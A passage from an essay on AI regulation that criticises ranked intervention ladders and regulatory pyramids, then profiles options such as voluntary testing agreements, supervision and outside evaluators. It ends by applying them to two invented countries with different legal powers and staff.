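By convention, researchers may take the median of ordinal scores but not the mean, though Collier and colleagues report that scholars dispute this rule. The reversal above doesn't depend on whether the rule is right.

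A legislature could get a stable order by deciding which dimension matters most. If it ranked the options by compulsion and used access only to break ties, it would always put supervision first, the law second and the agreement last. But it would have to prefer the slightest gain in compulsion to any amount of access. Or it could decide how much access is worth how much compulsion, as the tenant has to do with space and rent. This is reasonable as long as the legislature admits that another could choose differently.

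Adding more dimensions usually makes ranking harder. Suppose a coin toss decided which of two options was higher on each dimension. With two dimensions, one option would be higher on both half the time. With three, one would be higher on all of them a quarter of the time, and with six, only once in 32. Real options are less random than that, since legal power often brings access with it, but more dimensions still tend to make it less likely that one option is higher on all of them.

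Collier and colleagues don't regard a partial order as a failure. They cite a warning that treating data as more precise than they are can distort the information in them. A minister who hears that two options cannot be ranked learns that the choice between them depends on what the government wants.

### Where ladders mislead

Governments also combine options instead of moving from one to the next. Anthropic and OpenAI are subject to SB 53, test their models with the government under voluntary agreements, and have signed the White House Accord. A country that passes a planning law should keep its testing agreements, because its officials will need the testers' skill to judge the plans.

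Combining options can also change how useful each one is. For instance, Gujarat's more honest audits might have achieved little without a regulator that could act on them.

The same option can also be stronger under one government than another. Braithwaite acknowledges that poor countries struggle to escalate against powerful corporations. In AI, rich countries may struggle too, because so few people have the right skills. A supervision law could be the strictest regime in the world if the government has a hundred experts, but it might mostly produce unread reports if the government has only five.

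The order of the rungs can be doubtful even when they are ranked by a single value. Dawson (2016), in *Snakes and Ladders*, asks why Nuffield puts a cycle lane above an information campaign when the lane takes away nobody's freedom and may add to it. He also doubts that taxing tobacco is obviously worse than paying people to quit, and concludes that no clear measure orders the rungs. Whistleblower protection would be just as hard to place, because it restricts an employer and frees its employees.

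Dawson's more serious complaint is that people generally climb a ladder from the bottom, so the natural reading of Nuffield's ladder is that a government should stay as low as it can. He thinks the British coalition government read it this way and used it to justify voluntary deals with industry.

He gives the example of a country worried about rising alcohol use. A government that followed the ladder would begin by doing nothing and move up one rung at a time as each policy failed, even if it had good evidence that information campaigns would make no difference. Raising the price might work but hurt poor drinkers most. Restricting where and when shops sell alcohol might be fairer and more effective, even though it is higher on the ladder.

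Dawson also finds two meanings in the rule that governments should choose the least restrictive measure. On one reading, officials settle the goal first and then pick the mildest measure that can best achieve it. On the other, they may use a tougher measure only after milder ones have failed.

An AI regulator can learn from a late report or a small security lapse and then get tougher, but it can't wait for a voluntary agreement to fail if the failure would be a model that helps somebody release a pathogen. For the worst risks, officials should decide how much safety they need and choose the mildest measure they expect to provide it, even if nobody has tried anything milder.

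Griffiths and West (2015), in *A balanced intervention ladder*, dispute the assumption that people have the most autonomy when the state does nothing. They propose a two-sided ladder, on which an intervention can add to autonomy or reduce it. Their argument transfers well to AI developers. A rule that made every developer pause in the same circumstances would restrict each of them, but it would also let each one pause without falling behind, a benefit that a ranking based only on restriction would leave out.

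Paetkau (2024) argues in *Ladders and stairs* that Nuffield's ladder focuses blame on individuals and obscures failings in the wider system. Similarly, a scale of measures against one careless developer could distract officials from the competition that makes all developers hurry.

Gentle measures can also do harm. Nuffield's own report describes "Bike Ed", an Australian programme that taught children to cycle safely. The programme raised the risk of injury overall and doubled it for boys, probably because the children or their parents became too confident. Voluntary testing could have a similar effect if officials or customers took a few good results as proof that a model was safe.

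### How defenders of ordered schemes reply

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics anticipated some of this. Its report says that doing nothing also needs a justification, because a country without speed limits, for example, may have more road deaths. It describes the ladder as a way to compare how intrusive and acceptable policies are, not as a formula. It also tells governments to weigh the benefits and economic costs.

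That is a fair defence of the report. Dawson accepts that the council isn't responsible for how ministers used the ladder, but he thinks it should have seen the result coming. He seems to be right, because a busy minister is more likely to remember a picture of a ladder than the qualifications around it. He also argues that a ladder based on freedom alone is hard to reconcile with a report in which fairness and effectiveness also matter.

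Braithwaite says that listening flexibly to the people involved is more fundamental to his theory than the pyramid. He has also added a "pyramid of supports", in which regulators help firms build on what they do well, so that leading firms raise their standards and pull the laggards up towards them. *When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward* (Kolieb, 2015) proposes a "regulatory diamond" to strengthen the pyramid. These revisions make room for technical help, such as the nuclear classifier that government scientists helped Anthropic build, which would fit poorly on a scale made up only of punishments.

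Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, suggests a pyramid of "networked escalation" for countries that lack the power to escalate alone. The regulator would bring in allies, such as non-governmental organisations and social movements, to watch both the state and business. For AI, those allies might include evaluators such as METR, or a larger country's testing institute.

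Neil Gunningham, Peter Grabosky and their colleagues developed an approach called smart regulation in a 1998 book, based on the view that several policy instruments usually work better than one. Their version of the pyramid has three faces, as Gunningham and Sinclair (2017) describe in *Smart Regulation*. Government acts on the first, moving from persuasion through warning letters and administrative notices to civil penalties and beyond. Firms or their industry regulate themselves on the second, and commercial or non-commercial third parties act on the last. Pressure can increase on any face.

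Officials might send an AI developer a warning while an industry body suspends one of the developer's models and an insurer raises its premium. The insurer could still go further if the officials were too weak to do so.

The three-sided pyramid answers the complaint that governments combine options well, and it partly addresses the problem of weak governments, but it doesn't restore a single ranking. Each face has its own order, and the pyramid doesn't show whether an insurer's threat to end its cover is stronger or weaker than a government fine. In Collier and colleagues' terms, it is a partial order, which makes it more realistic than a ladder.

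### Comparing options by profile

Dawson suggests thinking of policy as a sound mixing desk, where each control stands for a different value and turning one up may mean adjusting the others. A government could similarly profile each option for engaging developers, recording how much the option provides of the four things a government may want, and how much legal power and how many staff it needs.

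Each entry below is a rough judgement based on the evidence about that option, assuming the government has the powers and staff needed to carry it out.

| | Information | Technical help | Restraint | Accountability | Legal power needed | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave alone** | Low | Low | Low | Low | None | Hardly any |
| **Override or punish** | Low | Low | High, for a time | Low | High | Few to give the order, more to judge it well |
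| **Voluntary agreement** | High, on models the developer shares | High | Low | Low | None | Some, all skilled |
| **Required self-regulation** | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Some |
| **Continuous supervision** | High | Medium | High | Medium | High | Many, mostly skilled |
| **Public duties for safety staff** | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | High | Some |
| **Outside evaluators** | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | None if invited, high if compulsory | Few |

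Some pairs of options can still be ranked if we compare only their benefits. Supervision does at least as well as every other option on each of the four benefits, except that voluntary agreements provide more technical help. In this limited sense, supervision can fairly be called stronger than a planning law. But it also needs the most staff, and without them most of its high ratings would fall to low.

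The entries can't meaningfully be added up, because "low", "medium" and "high", like the numbers in the invented example, give an order but not the size of the gaps. A profile also works poorly as a threat, since a developer can't tell from it what will happen next. Officials who had already made up their minds could probably find a row to support them. Publishing the entries and the reasons for them before choosing an option would help, because critics could then challenge a particular judgement, such as that outside evaluators provide little restraint.

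A government can use a profile to choose its options and still enforce them in escalating steps. For example, a regulator that requires safety plans can publish the steps it will take when a plan is late or inadequate.

### Two invented governments

The same frontier developer does business in two hypothetical countries, Arland and Brenia. Arland's law lets its AI office demand documents, fine developers and delay a release for 30 days. The office has eight staff, mostly lawyers, and only one has tested a frontier model. Brenia has 120 engineers, biologists and former intelligence officers who test models well, but it has no power to demand anything from the developer.

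Arland has eight people, fewer than half of the 20 it might need to supervise one developer continuously. Its law would allow such supervision, which looks best in the table. But the eight would probably end up reviewing committees and procedures, much as the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank did, because that is the work they know how to do.

Arland would do better to use its legal power to make other people produce the evidence. It could require the developer to:

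- write a safety plan and follow it
- appoint a reporting officer, with a fixed list of events to report
- accept an outside evaluator that the office chooses and a common fund pays
- give the office written reasons when it dismisses safety staff

The lawyers could check much of this themselves, but they couldn't judge the evaluator's tests, so Arland should pay a second team to repeat some of them. If the two teams disagreed about something serious, the office could delay the release while it found out why. A second team wouldn't help if both teams made the same mistake, so the office has good reason to spend its next hiring budget on engineers instead of more lawyers.

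Brenia should start with a voluntary agreement. Brenia's experts know about weapons and foreign hackers, which gives the developer a reason to let them in. In return, Brenia could ask for terms such as a written answer to every serious finding, and include those terms in its contracts if it buys the developer's products.

But if the developer refuses, Brenia's 120 experts can learn only from the public version of the model. Brenia therefore needs a short law more than a detailed one. A duty to report serious incidents, a right for testers to enter, and a power to delay a release for a few weeks would provide most of what it lacks. Its experts could decide many of the technical details case by case, provided they gave written reasons and the developer could appeal.

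If the options were ranked with voluntary agreements near the bottom, both governments would start with those. That suits Brenia, but Arland has almost no staff to send to developers. The same ranking would put Arland's legal powers far above anything Brenia has. Yet a developer that wanted to hide a bad test result would have more to fear from Brenia's testers, once it had let them in, than from Arland's lawyers.

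The two countries could also help each other, with Arland using its law to get access to the model and Brenia lending people to test it. They would have to agree on who could see the results and how to keep them secret. The developer would probably object, reasonably, that two governments would know its secrets instead of one.
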